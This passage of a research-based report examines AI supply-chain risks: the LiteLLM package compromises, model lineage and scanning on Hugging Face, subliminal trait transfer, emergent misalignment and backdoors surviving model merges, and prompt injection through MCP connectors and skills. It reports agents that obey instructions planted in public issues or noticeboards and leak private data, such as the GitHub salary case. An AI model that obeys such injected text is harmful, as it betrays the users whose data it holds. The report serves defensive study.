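The attacker published nothing for another 11 days. On 21 October they changed the release process to take its source code from an imitation of LiteLLM's repository, whose name differed from the real one by a hyphen. Version 1.107.0 appeared on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC. Malicious container images, which bundle LiteLLM with everything it needs to run, followed six minutes later.

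The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) credits Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, with reporting the attack at 12:06, just after five in the morning at LiteLLM. The team learned of the malicious release shortly before six, and removing the container images took longer because someone had to wake the people with access to them.

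| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| How the attackers published | directly, with a stolen PyPI token | through LiteLLM's own release process |
| Upload to first report | 79 minutes | about 26 minutes |
| First report to removal from PyPI | 72 minutes | 77 minutes |
| Downloads | over 119,000 | about 49,000 |
| LiteLLM's container images | clean | malicious for over two and a half hours |

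People noticed the second attack much sooner than the first, but removing the package took about as long. Downloads fell from about 780 a minute in the first attack to 470 in the second, possibly because more users were pinning their versions or waiting before updating. However, PyPI made the first count and Wiz the second, so the figures may not be comparable.

Singh (2026) found in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* that the malicious code ran whenever a Python program started, even one that never used LiteLLM. The code stole browser passwords, cloud credentials, tokens for AI tools and, from LiteLLM gateways, the model companies' keys. It also installed a backdoor that fetched new instructions every hour. According to the Korean account, users should therefore delete the malicious files before reinstalling LiteLLM and replace every secret the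 computer could access.

Police in Australia have charged two men alleged to belong to TeamPCP, the group linked to the March attack. The October attacker remains unidentified.

### Why the checks passed the malicious releases

In March, the attacker needed only a copy of the maintainers' token to publish a LiteLLM release, because PyPI does not review releases before publishing them. Afterwards, LiteLLM moved its release process into a separate repository and adopted trusted publishing, which ties releases to an automated process. FutureSearch had argued that trusted publishing would have prevented the attack. It would at least have made the stolen token useless, but the October attacker controlled the process that PyPI trusted.

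LiteLLM's review rules worked at first. The attacker tried to get the change to the release process approved in the normal way, but failed because few people could approve it. They then used the owner's token to turn the restrictions off.

Normally, an engineer started a release and a special account, tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, had to approve it. That week, the team had relaxed the rule to release more often, so any second engineer could approve. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used them to start and approve the release. Wang points out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the old rule anyway. But that would have been another conspicuous change, which someone might have noticed.

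Reading LiteLLM's public source would not have revealed either attack, because the malicious code was never in it. This supports the prediction that serious failures will often arise where the version people checked differs from the one that runs. Comparing the release with the source could have exposed both attacks, though the October one would have taken some care to spot. Singh found five altered files in the source archive on PyPI. Four contained a harmless edit that was also in genuine LiteLLM releases. The fifth had one extra line telling the build tool to include another folder, which was missing from the archive. A tool that flagged every difference would have flagged the genuine releases too.

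### Users who had never chosen LiteLLM

LiteLLM reached McMahon indirectly, through a tool that his code editor, Cursor, was starting. FutureSearch had written the tool for AI assistants and mostly stopped using it. The tool depended on LiteLLM but did not specify a version, so the helper program that downloaded the tool's dependencies fetched the newest one, released six minutes earlier.

Others could get it by installing a package that depends on it, such as an AI framework, which supplies ready-made parts for building AI applications. They might not know that LiteLLM was included. FutureSearch checked which versions each of the 2,337 dependent packages would have accepted during the March attack:

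| Versions of LiteLLM accepted | Packages | Could install a malicious version |
|---|---|---|
| any | 283 | yes |
| any above a minimum | 1,388 | yes |
| a range that included the malicious versions | 383 | yes |
| a range that ended before them | 74 | no |
| one exact, safe version | 209 | no |

Altogether, 88% of the packages that depended directly on LiteLLM could have brought in a malicious version. The true number of exposed packages is higher, because FutureSearch did not count indirect dependents. But a package that allowed a malicious version did harm only if someone installed it afresh during the attack. An application with a lockfile from before the attack was safe until someone updated the file.

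PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations during the attack took the latest version, based on a comparison of downloads in that period with the usual rate of about 1,700 a minute. LiteLLM's official container image was safe in March because it used fixed versions of its dependencies. In October the official images were malicious, and anyone who requested the one labelled "latest" received the attacker's code. PyPI recommends waiting about three days before installing a new release, which would have avoided both attacks.

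Attackers have also taken over AI packages other than LiteLLM. In May 2026 they published a malicious version of Mistral AI's Python package, in a campaign that also hit more than 170 npm packages. LiteLLM did not expose its users to that version, because it sends requests to Mistral directly instead of installing Mistral's package (LiteLLM's *Security Update*). An application that uses LiteLLM can likewise do without a separate package for each model company. The application then depends on fewer packages but relies more heavily on LiteLLM.

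### Ordinary risks and those that AI adds

Most of what went wrong could have happened to any popular package. Event-stream and xz utils also had releases that differed from their public source, and the Shai-Hulud worm also used stolen tokens to spread between packages. Loose version ranges are normal on npm, and forgetting to revoke a leaked key is an old mistake. The targets in March included phone software and security scanners, so the attackers seem to have gone wherever their stolen credentials worked.

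LiteLLM is also weak evidence for the prediction that attackers favour components with few maintainers. By October the company behind it had paid engineers and a director of security, though having staff did not ensure that someone revoked the key.

The concentration of model keys is more specific to AI. Other programs hold valuable passwords too, but a model key is easy to exploit because anyone who has it can run expensive models at the owner's expense. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that within about four and a half hours of the October upload, someone was testing stolen Amazon cloud accounts to see which AI models the accounts could use. The attacker had also looked mainly for model keys inside LiteLLM's own systems. A spending limit on each key would reduce the loss, but a thief could still use the key up to that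 limit.

Build servers have long downloaded packages unattended, but they are usually machines set aside for that purpose. Cursor's helper did the same on a developer's laptop, which held personal files and passwords, and McMahon had not typed an install command. FutureSearch has since moved its tool to a remote server, so users no longer download its dependencies but have to trust FutureSearch's copy, which they cannot inspect.

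The October attack also depended on the permissions LiteLLM had given its agents. They needed permission to propose changes to certain repositories, but they were given the owner's control over all of them. If they had used a separate account that could only propose changes, the attacker could have suggested a change, but somebody else would still have had to accept it.

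## Hugging Face and models built from other models

LiteLLM passes requests to models that run on other companies' servers. Developers can also download a model and run it themselves, often from Hugging Face, a public hub that does for models what npm does for JavaScript packages. It held 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026). Many of these models are altered copies of others, which may be altered copies themselves.

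### Five ways to build on a model

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Suppose the tennis club wants Courtbook to answer members' questions with a model of its own. The developer can start from somebody else's model in five ways:

| Method | What the developer does | What comes from the parent model |
|---|---|---|
| fine-tuning | continues the training on new examples, such as answered questions about bookings | all the weights, slightly changed |
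| adapter | leaves the weights alone and trains a small set of numbers to add to them | nothing in the adapter file, but it works only with the parent loaded |
| compression | stores each weight less precisely, so that the model runs on a cheaper computer | all the weights, rounded |
| merging | combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them | a share of each parent's weights |
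| training on output | has one model write examples and trains another on them | text, but no weights |

Adapters are popular because they are small. In a table of weights with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full fine-tuning can change all 16 million numbers. LoRA, a common adapter method, instead trains two thin tables whose product is added to the large one. At rank 8, the thin tables measure 4,000 × 8 and 8 × 4,000, so together they hold 64,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many as in the full table.

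*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) describes the family of IBM's language model Granite 3.1, which had 147 members. Eighteen were built directly from IBM's original, five by fine-tuning and 13 by compression. Sixteen of those 18 had no descendants. The other two, both fine-tuned, had descendants, one many more than the other, and the family tree reached a fifth generation.

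A model's ancestors resemble transitive dependencies. An adapter is the closest match, because its user has to load the parent model too. The other methods of reusing weights copy them, as many projects copied Brotli's code, so fixing the parent does not fix its children. If IBM corrected a fault in Granite, someone with a fourth-generation model would have to wait for two other developers to redo their work before redoing their own. Even an adapter might not work with the corrected model, because it consists of adjustments to the old weights.

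Models are also harder to review than packages. A reviewer who compares two versions of textfill can see which lines changed and usually work out why. Comparing a model with its parent produces a very long list of slightly different numbers, and nobody can tell from it how the model will behave.

### Licences and documentation down the line

Laufer and colleagues analysed the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Many families consist of one well-known model and many others built directly from it, but some lines of descent run to nearly 40 generations.

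Of 320,065 links between parent and child models, 15% involved a change of licence, usually to a more permissive one. Google's Gemma licence, for instance, forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include its terms. When a child's licence differs, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such restrictions. Laufer and colleagues suspect that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of being sued.

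Documentation also shrinks as models are built from other models. Each model on Hugging Face has a page called a model card, where its maker can describe its training, intended uses and known problems. A parent model's card is on average about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derived models have cards that mention automatic generation. A fifth-generation model may therefore have less documentation than any of the models it descends from.

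Legal notices tend to disappear too. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) followed datasets into models and models into applications. They found both a licence text and a copyright notice in 74.2% of the applications with permissive licences, but in only 3.2% of the models. Of the applications that used a model with both, only 5.75% kept the model's notice.

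### Missing and false parents

The study by Laufer and colleagues could count only relations that developers had recorded. Hugging Face's field for naming a parent is optional, and nobody verifies it. Bin Adil and Aamir cite an earlier survey in which more than 60% of models documented no parent. Some of those models were trained from scratch and have no parent, so the share with a missing parent is lower. Records of training data are also incomplete. Jewitt and colleagues looked at 152,246 models, which were those with at least one "like" and their recorded ancestors. They could link only 26% to a dataset, even when they counted the ancestors' data.

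The text of a model's card sometimes names its parent when the official field does not. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested a simple program that ignores the official field and picks out model names from the card's text. The program found the right parent in 54.3% of 2,055 cases. Other records name the parent but don't specify whether the child is a fine-tuned or a compressed version. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) tries to predict this missing information.

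False claims about a model's origin are harder to settle. In 2024 a project called Llama3-V turned out to be largely a copy of another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. In July 2025 an anonymous group accused Huawei of deriving its model Pangu Pro from Alibaba's Qwen. The group measured how much the weights vary from layer to layer and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated ones. Huawei denied the accusation, the analysis disappeared from the web, and no neutral party could repeat it.

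Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool to help with such disputes by comparing small samples of the models' weights. In a test on 15 models with well-documented histories, it identified the correct parent in all 13 cases where the parent was among the eight candidates. It can also estimate how much each model contributed to a merge. But the test was small, and someone determined to disguise a model's origins may be able to do so. Comparing weights also cannot reveal whether one model was trained on another's output.

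### What the hub checks

Hugging Face scans every file for malware each time a repository changes, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. Many models use pickle, a Python file format that can run any code its maker has put inside when the file is loaded. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that the hub therefore lists the functions each pickle file calls. A safer format, safetensors, stores the weights without runnable code.

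The hub's scanners miss some malicious files and flag some harmless ones. For *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), researchers uploaded malicious test files in a format called Skops, which none of the scanners supported, and the hub labelled them "Safe". It labelled some harmless files in another format "Unsafe". The security company Trail of Bits also got a malicious pickle file past the scanners, as it reports in *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025). *DITTO* (2026) describes another weakness in pickle scanners and presents a new scanner that caught every malicious file in a test set, with 0.7% false alarms, although the researchers who built it also assembled the test set.

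A clean scan does not help a developer who receives the wrong model. Programs usually request a model by its author's name and the model's name, and when an author deletes an account, Hugging Face lets anyone register the author's name again. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) searched the model catalogues of Google's and Microsoft's cloud services for models whose authors' accounts no longer existed. They registered some of the abandoned names and uploaded test models under the original model names. Both services then ran the researchers' models in place of the originals, which gave the researchers access to the machines running them. This was a demonstration, and they removed the harmful part afterwards. Google now searches for orphaned models every day.

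The risk is greater if the original author moved a model to a new account before deleting the old account. Hugging Face redirects requests to the new address, so users don't notice the move. Once a stranger takes the old name, the same requests go to the stranger's model. As in the npm attacks, a different person now controls the name. A developer who requests an exact revision as well as the name should get an error instead of the stranger's model.

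All these checks concern whether a file is safe to open and comes from the expected place. A model that recommends dangerous doses of medicine could pass them all. Its model card may report tests of its behaviour, but its maker writes the card, and a child model can behave differently from its tested parent.

### Preferences that travel in lists of numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model can pick up another's preferences from data that appear to have nothing to do with them. They called this subliminal learning. A typical experiment goes like this:

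1. The researchers tell a model that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. This model is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers.
3. They throw away every answer that contains anything except numbers.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction about owls.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and compare its answers with those of a second student, which learned from a teacher without the instruction.

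In many cases, the first student names the teacher's animal much more frequently. Cloud and colleagues found the same effect when they replaced the numbers with computer code or written reasoning, and when they replaced the favourite animal with a tendency towards harmful answers. In their number experiments, the effect appeared only when the teacher and student shared a base model or already behaved alike. They also proved that if both start from the same weights, a small enough step of imitation, on any data, cannot take the student further from the teacher's training goal. Learning to copy the teacher's numbers also moves the student's other habits towards the teacher's.

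A reviewer could approve both the student's base model and the lists of numbers, and the student could still have an unwanted trait. The main replication, *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026), trained a classifier to distinguish lists written by a teacher model that favored pandas from ordinary lists. The classifier scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.50.

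The replication confirmed the effect but found it very uneven. In the most striking result, which used the Chinese model Qwen, a student whose teacher expressed admiration for Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But some Qwen students became less likely to name the teacher's animal, as with the elephant and the dog. Ministral, a European model, showed almost no effect with any trait. Van der Weijden and colleagues do not know why, though finding out could help developers prevent the problem.

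Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, are more sceptical. In their experiments, subliminal learning was strongest with adapters of middling size and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the conversation began with the standard instruction it had seen in training, but in 13% without it, close to the original model's 9%. They conclude that traits spread unreliably this way. That seems right for any one trait, but adapters are so widely used that a weakness specific to them still matters. Testers can also easily miss a trait that appears only in some contexts.

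That problem appears clearly in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the training step ten times. Each student became the next one's teacher, and every student was a fresh copy of Qwen that saw only numbers:

| Model | Answers that mentioned owls |
|---|---|
| original Qwen | 0% |
| first teacher, trained on text about owls | 100% |
| first student | 55.6% |
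| tenth student | 21.1% |

When the researchers removed Qwen's standard instruction, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but their internal activity was still shifted in the direction of the owl-loving teachers. When the researchers added a student's shift to the activity of an untouched Qwen, that model began to mention owls even without the instruction. A tester who looked only at the students' answers would have declared them free of the trait. Other traits may fade faster, because Vo and colleagues studied one harmless preference in one model and picked two of their three chains because the first teachers produced plenty of usable numbers.

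Filtering by meaning may not be enough either. *You Didn't Have to Say it Like that* (2026) used faithful paraphrases of ordinary text instead of numbers, and two of the five traits it tested passed strongly. A student can also acquire a related trait, such as a liking for a different colour from the teacher's, which a test for the teacher's exact preference would miss. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) maps this for 30 colours. The effect is still most reliable when teacher and student share a base model, but *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent work in which traits passed between different models when the training questions covered many subjects. The teachers in most of these studies had unusually strong, artificial preferences, so models in ordinary use may pass on much less.

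### Merged models

Merging needs no training, which makes it a cheap way to combine skills. In the simplest kind, the developer chooses a proportion λ and computes

merged = (1 − λ) × first + λ × second

for every weight. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, used this to study what happens to behaviour that nobody trained for. They took two adapters for the same model, one trained on bad medical advice and the other on risky financial advice. Both also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, a side effect known as emergent misalignment. The table gives the share of this side effect that survived in a version of Qwen:

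| Share of the second adapter (λ) | Second adapter has the side effect too | Second adapter is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 78% |
| 30% | 83% | 37% |
| 50% | 95% | 1% |

Merging a harmful model with a harmless one dilutes the harmful behaviour, so some researchers have proposed merging as a defence. *BadJudge* (2025) uses it against backdoors, which are behaviours triggered by a secret signal in the input. But merging doesn't dilute all harmful behaviour equally. When the harmless adapter made up 40% of the merge, 10% of the general misalignment remained, compared with 37% of the bad medical advice. Zhou and Rodolà warn that a developer who checks a merged model with general questions may find nothing wrong even though it still gives dangerous answers about medicine. They merged only adapters, and full models may behave differently. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) notes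 that a backdoor in one contributed model can also survive a merge, depending on the proportions.

It is more troubling if a merge produces behaviour that its parts barely show. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, altered pairs of models in advance so that combining them would undo their safety training. They then sent harmful requests to the results:

| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral |
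|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 3.1% | 1.0% | 25.0% |
| The same model after alteration | 26.3% | 23.3% | 23.1% |
| Merge of the two original models | 1.9% | 3.1% | 24.0% |

Merging the altered pairs raised the share of harmful answers to between 71.9% and 85.4%. This is the closest parallel among models to Courtbook's password leak. Even before merging, the altered Llama models gave many more harmful answers than the originals, although Li and colleagues call the altered models comparable to the originals. A tester who compared the Llama models with their originals would have had good reason to be suspicious, but the same comparison would not have exposed the altered Mistral model. The attack requires the victim to merge both prepared models, which limits the danger, though one person could publish the two under different names.

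### Bills of materials for AI

An AI bill of materials extends the SBOM to models. It can record a model's architecture, training settings, training process and datasets, according to *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026). Both main SBOM formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for AI. *AIBoMGen* (2026) reports that few organisations use them, partly because people have to update the lists by hand.

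*AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) compared the formats against a checklist of security information about language models. SPDX 3.0 could record a model's identity, its licence and a short summary of its test results. CycloneDX 1.6 covered little beyond basic identity. Neither had standard fields for whether a file is safe to load, which adapters or compression its maker had used, or the results of tests on the running model. A developer can add these details as free text, but other people's programs may not be able to find them.

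The American and European SBOM rules described earlier concern software in general, and the European one has not taken effect yet. In 2026, a buyer who wants to know a model's full ancestry will probably have to negotiate for that information.

An accurate list of a model's base model and training data can still leave out where a trait came from. For one of the tenth-generation students that liked owls, the list would include Qwen as the base model and a file of numbers as the training data. To trace the preference to its source, a reader would also need to know which model generated those numbers, which model generated the numbers used to train that model, and so on back to the first teacher.

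## Agents assembled from tools that were approved separately

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it do more than produce text, such as read files, search the web or send e-mail. Different people usually make these tools, and reviewers look at them one at a time. The user then chooses which to combine, and probably nobody has tested that particular set.

### How an agent gets its tools

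Agents access many tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared set of rules that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) describes its parts. The host is an application, such as Claude Desktop, that contains a model. The host uses a client to connect to MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools. Anthropic uses the term "connector" for a server that users can add.

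Suppose Courtbook's developer builds an assistant for the tennis club's secretary and adds a connector for the calendar:

1. The connector supplies a description of each tool, such as "lists the bookings for a given day".
2. The client adds the descriptions to the text that the model reads.
3. When the secretary asks about Tuesday, the model writes a request to use the tool.
4. The client sends the request to the connector and adds the answer to the model's text.

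Agents also gain abilities from skills, which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts. Users can download skills from registries such as ClawHub. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Safe Skills Collide* that an agent has the abilities of all its installed skills at once unless the application keeps the skills apart.

### Three tools and one leak

Suppose the assistant has three tools. One reads the club's online noticeboard, where anyone can post, one reads the members' files, and one sends e-mail. The secretary asks for a summary of the noticeboard, but a stranger has posted a message telling AI assistants to send the members' details to an outside address. If the model obeys, the stranger gets the details, although every tool worked as described. With any two of the tools, this leak could not happen:

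| Tools the assistant has | Can the stranger get the members' details? |
|---|---|
| noticeboard and files | no, the assistant cannot send them anywhere |
| noticeboard and e-mail | no, the assistant cannot read them |
| files and e-mail | no, the assistant never sees the stranger's message |
| all three | yes |

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives a name to the combination of access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send data out. This combination is dangerous because models follow instructions in the text they read and cannot reliably identify who gave them. Log4Shell was a similar fault, but Log4j's maintainers could stop the library from interpreting logged text. The same fix would not work for an assistant, which has to interpret what it reads to be useful.

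One connector can supply all three abilities. In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this with GitHub's official connector (*GitHub MCP Exploited*, 2025). A user with a public and a private repository asked an agent running Claude 4 Opus to look at the problems reported in the public one. One report contained a stranger's instructions. The agent followed them and published private information, including the user's salary. Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each action by default, but many choose "Always Allow".

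heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* confirms that the demonstration did not use a bug in the connector. Invariant Labs therefore argued that GitHub could not fix the problem alone. That August, GitHub (2025) began scanning the connector's exchanges with public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. This closes off a common kind of theft, but a scanner looking for tokens would probably let a salary through.

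*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that when a forbidden result requires several abilities together, two agents that could not reach it separately may reach it jointly. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) constructs pairs of agents that are each safe on every input but unsafe when they can exchange messages. Checking only the parts therefore cannot guarantee that the whole is safe, though neither proof shows how often real combinations fail.

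### Who reviews a connector

The operators of the official MCP Registry check that publishers own the names they use, and leave code scanning to others. Under the registry's *Moderation Policy*, they remove only illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers.

Anthropic does more for the connectors in its own directory. It scans each submission automatically and normally lists it with a "Community" label. It selects some for a slower review, in which people test every tool, and labels those that pass "Verified". Anthropic warns that this review is not a security audit and that developers can change their tools afterwards, although its *Software Directory Policy* also provides for ongoing reviews. Users can also add connectors from outside the directory, which Anthropic has not reviewed. Docker, which runs another catalogue, ties the servers it builds to exact versions of their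 source code and has AI agents review updates.

Marketplace safety labels can be misleading. For *Beyond the Protocol* (2025), researchers submitted a malicious test server to three marketplaces. All three accepted it, and one labelled it "safe to use". The researchers had left out the harmful operation, which made the server harder for a scanner to detect than a working attack.

Even a sound review can soon be out of date. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the official registry. About 41% had changed their description, destination or other details while keeping the same identifiers, and 370 had moved to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a user's application can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. Of the servers that changed, at least half first did so within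 a day. The registry does not record what each tool does, so changes in a tool's behavior do not appear there.

A connector can also become malicious without any change to its own code, as FutureSearch's did in March 2026 when it brought in the poisoned LiteLLM package.

### Flaws and malicious code in the surveys

Most surveys scan code for suspicious patterns. Kraishan did this for MCP servers, and *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) covers skills from two marketplaces. Padilla's *Exposed by Design* (2026) instead tested servers running on the internet. *MalSkills* (2026) and a study by Liu and colleagues that *SKILLLITE* (2026) summarises looked for deliberately malicious skills.

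| Source | Examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* | 67,057 MCP servers | 833 vulnerable (1.2%) |
| Kraishan | 14,353 MCP servers | about 7.6% with a serious flaw |
| Padilla | 414 running MCP servers | 68 vulnerabilities |
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 skills | 26.1% with at least one vulnerability |
| Liu and colleagues, in *SKILLLITE* | 98,380 skills | 157 malicious (0.16%) |
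| *MalSkills* | 150,108 skills | 400 malicious (0.27%) |

Estimates of how many servers have flaws are hard to compare because scanners raise many false alarms. Kraishan checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand and confirmed 56%. For one type of flaw, which lets outsiders run commands, only 17% were real. Kraishan multiplied the rate for each type of flaw by the share confirmed, which reduced the estimated share of servers with a serious flaw from 11.1% to 7.6%.

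The most common serious flaws came from ordinary carelessness, such as leaving a server open to anyone on the network. Padilla also found that 91.8% of the tested servers did not use OAuth, a standard way of controlling access, though some may offer only public information. Kraishan found no tool descriptions with hidden instructions for the model, an attack that researchers have often demonstrated, but the scanner could have missed disguised ones. A server's popularity, measured in GitHub stars, had almost no correlation with the number of flaws found, and half of the servers had one star or none.

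Malicious skills make up a small share overall, but that share varies widely between registries. In early 2026 a campaign called ClawHavoc planted skills in the ClawHub registry to steal passwords and keys for AI models. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that investigators traced at least 1,184 of them to twelve accounts. Publishing required only an instruction file and an account more than a week old, and the attackers inflated download counts to push their skills up the rankings. *SKILLLITE* cites a lower count from Cisco of just over 800, about a fifth of the registry.

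Registries have since added scanners, but these miss many malicious skills. Of the 400 malicious skills in *MalSkills*, 262 were previously undisclosed and came from three registries that screen submissions. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand and calls this an undercount because its researchers lacked time to check everything their scanner flagged.

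*MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and concluded that most were familiar attacks on software packages in a new setting. They came from a few large campaigns. These skills were harmful on their own, which is evidence against the prediction that serious failures will mostly come from interactions between components. But the study searched for harmful skills, so it would not have counted leaks caused by combinations of harmless ones.

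### Safe models that someone combines on purpose

An early experiment on combinations involved models without tools. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, imagined an attacker with two models. One is capable but refuses harmful requests, and the other rarely refuses but is less capable. The attacker gives the capable model only the difficult, innocent part of a task, and the weaker model then does the easy, harmful part. These are some of the success rates:

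| Task | Weaker model alone | Capable model alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| code with a deliberate vulnerability | 3% | 0% | 43% |
| hacking scripts | 11% | 2% | 22% |
| nude images in unrealistic settings | 2% | 0% | 30% |

The capable model never has to produce anything harmful, so testing whether it refuses harmful requests won't reveal the problem. Its developer also can't test it together with models that other companies haven't released yet.

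The results have limits. Another AI model, GPT-4, judged the code, and a language model wrote the tasks. The first row also shows the pair with the largest gain. Mistral 7B, another of the weaker models, succeeded 24% of the time alone, which is hardly safe, and the best combination raised that to 50%. In a further test, on manipulative tweets, the readers were simulated. Jones and colleagues also did not try hard to get round the capable models' refusals, though doing so might have worked better than combining models for some tasks.

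The merged models that lost their safety training are a related case, but someone had altered both of their parts in advance. Later tests on agents are closer to the club secretary's situation because the user may have no harmful purpose.

### Skills tested alone and together

*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared single skills with combinations in a simulated environment. In the main test, one skill could find a target, such as a file or a device, and another could change it. Each skill alone caused harm in at most 1.4% of trials on average. When an agent had both and received an ordinary-sounding task, the average rose to 33.6%.

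That average combines very different rates: 0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 4% for GPT-5.4, 48% for GPT-5.5 and 92% for DeepSeek-V4. A newer model was not necessarily safer, and a registry that approved a pair of skills after testing them with one model would know little about how another model would use them. The scoring also explains part of the contrast with single skills, because a trial counted as harmful only if the second skill acted on the target that the first had found, which a single skill could hardly do.

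In another test, an agent that could install a harmful skill did so in 1.1% of trials on average, but in 83.9% when a separate reviewing skill had first endorsed the installation. The danger came from trusting a bad review, and a better check of the harmful skill could have prevented it. In a third test, agents approved 15.7% of risky requests when they had unrelated background information and 34.0% when they had advice that sounded like permission.

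Wang and colleagues estimated how common risky pairs of skills are in ClawHub, a real registry. They listed eight abilities, such as reading files and sending data over a network, and ten combinations that a cautious user would forbid. Of 1,520 skills, 651 had no forbidden combination on their own, but a scanner flagged at least one in 22% of the 211,575 pairs they form. A person then checked 200 of the matches with help from two AI models, and the results suggested that about 18% of all matches were real risks. The scanner had often flagged skills that only mentioned an ability without having it. Wang and colleagues estimate that roughly 4% of the pairs are risky, assuming that matches within the same pair tend to be right or wrong together.

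They also tested whether models would use such a combination. In one experiment, six models received the same direct request to download and run a file. They complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed, compared with 11 of 18 with a risky pair. The models' willingness mattered more than the skills. This is consistent with Xie and colleagues' main result, because a model that will carry out an openly dangerous request can do harm without a combination of skills. Xie and colleagues' ordinary-sounding tasks are a better test of the risk to an unsuspecting user.

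### What the remedies cost

Wang and colleagues' checker takes less than a thousandth of a second to check how data could flow between a new skill and those already installed. False alarms are a bigger problem than computing time. Someone with ten skills has 45 pairs, and at the measured rates could expect about ten warnings, of which two would be real. The checker also covers only ten forbidden combinations.

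Other products monitor an agent while it works and try to block attacks. Willison distrusts them because a product that stops 95% of attacks still lets some through. If attempts were independent, an attacker would be more likely than not to succeed at least once in 14 attempts.

Narrower permissions are more reliable, but they make the agent less useful. Invariant Labs proposes limiting an agent to one repository per session. This would have stopped the GitHub leak, but it would also stop the agent from copying a fix from one project to another. Invariant Labs says its rule preserves full functionality within those limits, but gives no figures for how much ordinary work falls outside them. Willison advises avoiding the dangerous combination altogether. The club's secretary could use one assistant to read the noticeboard and another to read members' files, but would have to carry information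 between them by hand.

Testing the finished assembly is the most direct remedy. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends it for groups of agents, and explains that testers must assemble all the agents and their infrastructure in a controlled environment and let them interact over many rounds. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that tests of single components can reduce this work only if testers know how the components affect each other. In a group of agents, some of those effects appear only while the system is running.

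As with packages, testing every combination is impractical. Xie and colleagues' main experiment covered only pairs of skills, yet it took 33,750 runs (150 cases, five conditions, nine models and five trials of each). Even for one set of tools, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and a silent update to any tool could make the result obsolete.

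Users could instead get their tools from fewer suppliers, each of which tests its own set. Willison's experience gives this some support, since companies promptly fixed almost all such leaks that researchers reported in the companies' products, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. But users would have less choice, and more of them would be exposed to the same flaws. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) found that MCP servers written in Java already rely overwhelmingly on one family of packages, Spring, so one flaw in Spring could affect many of them. A single supplier can also create the dangerous combination, as GitHub did with its connector.
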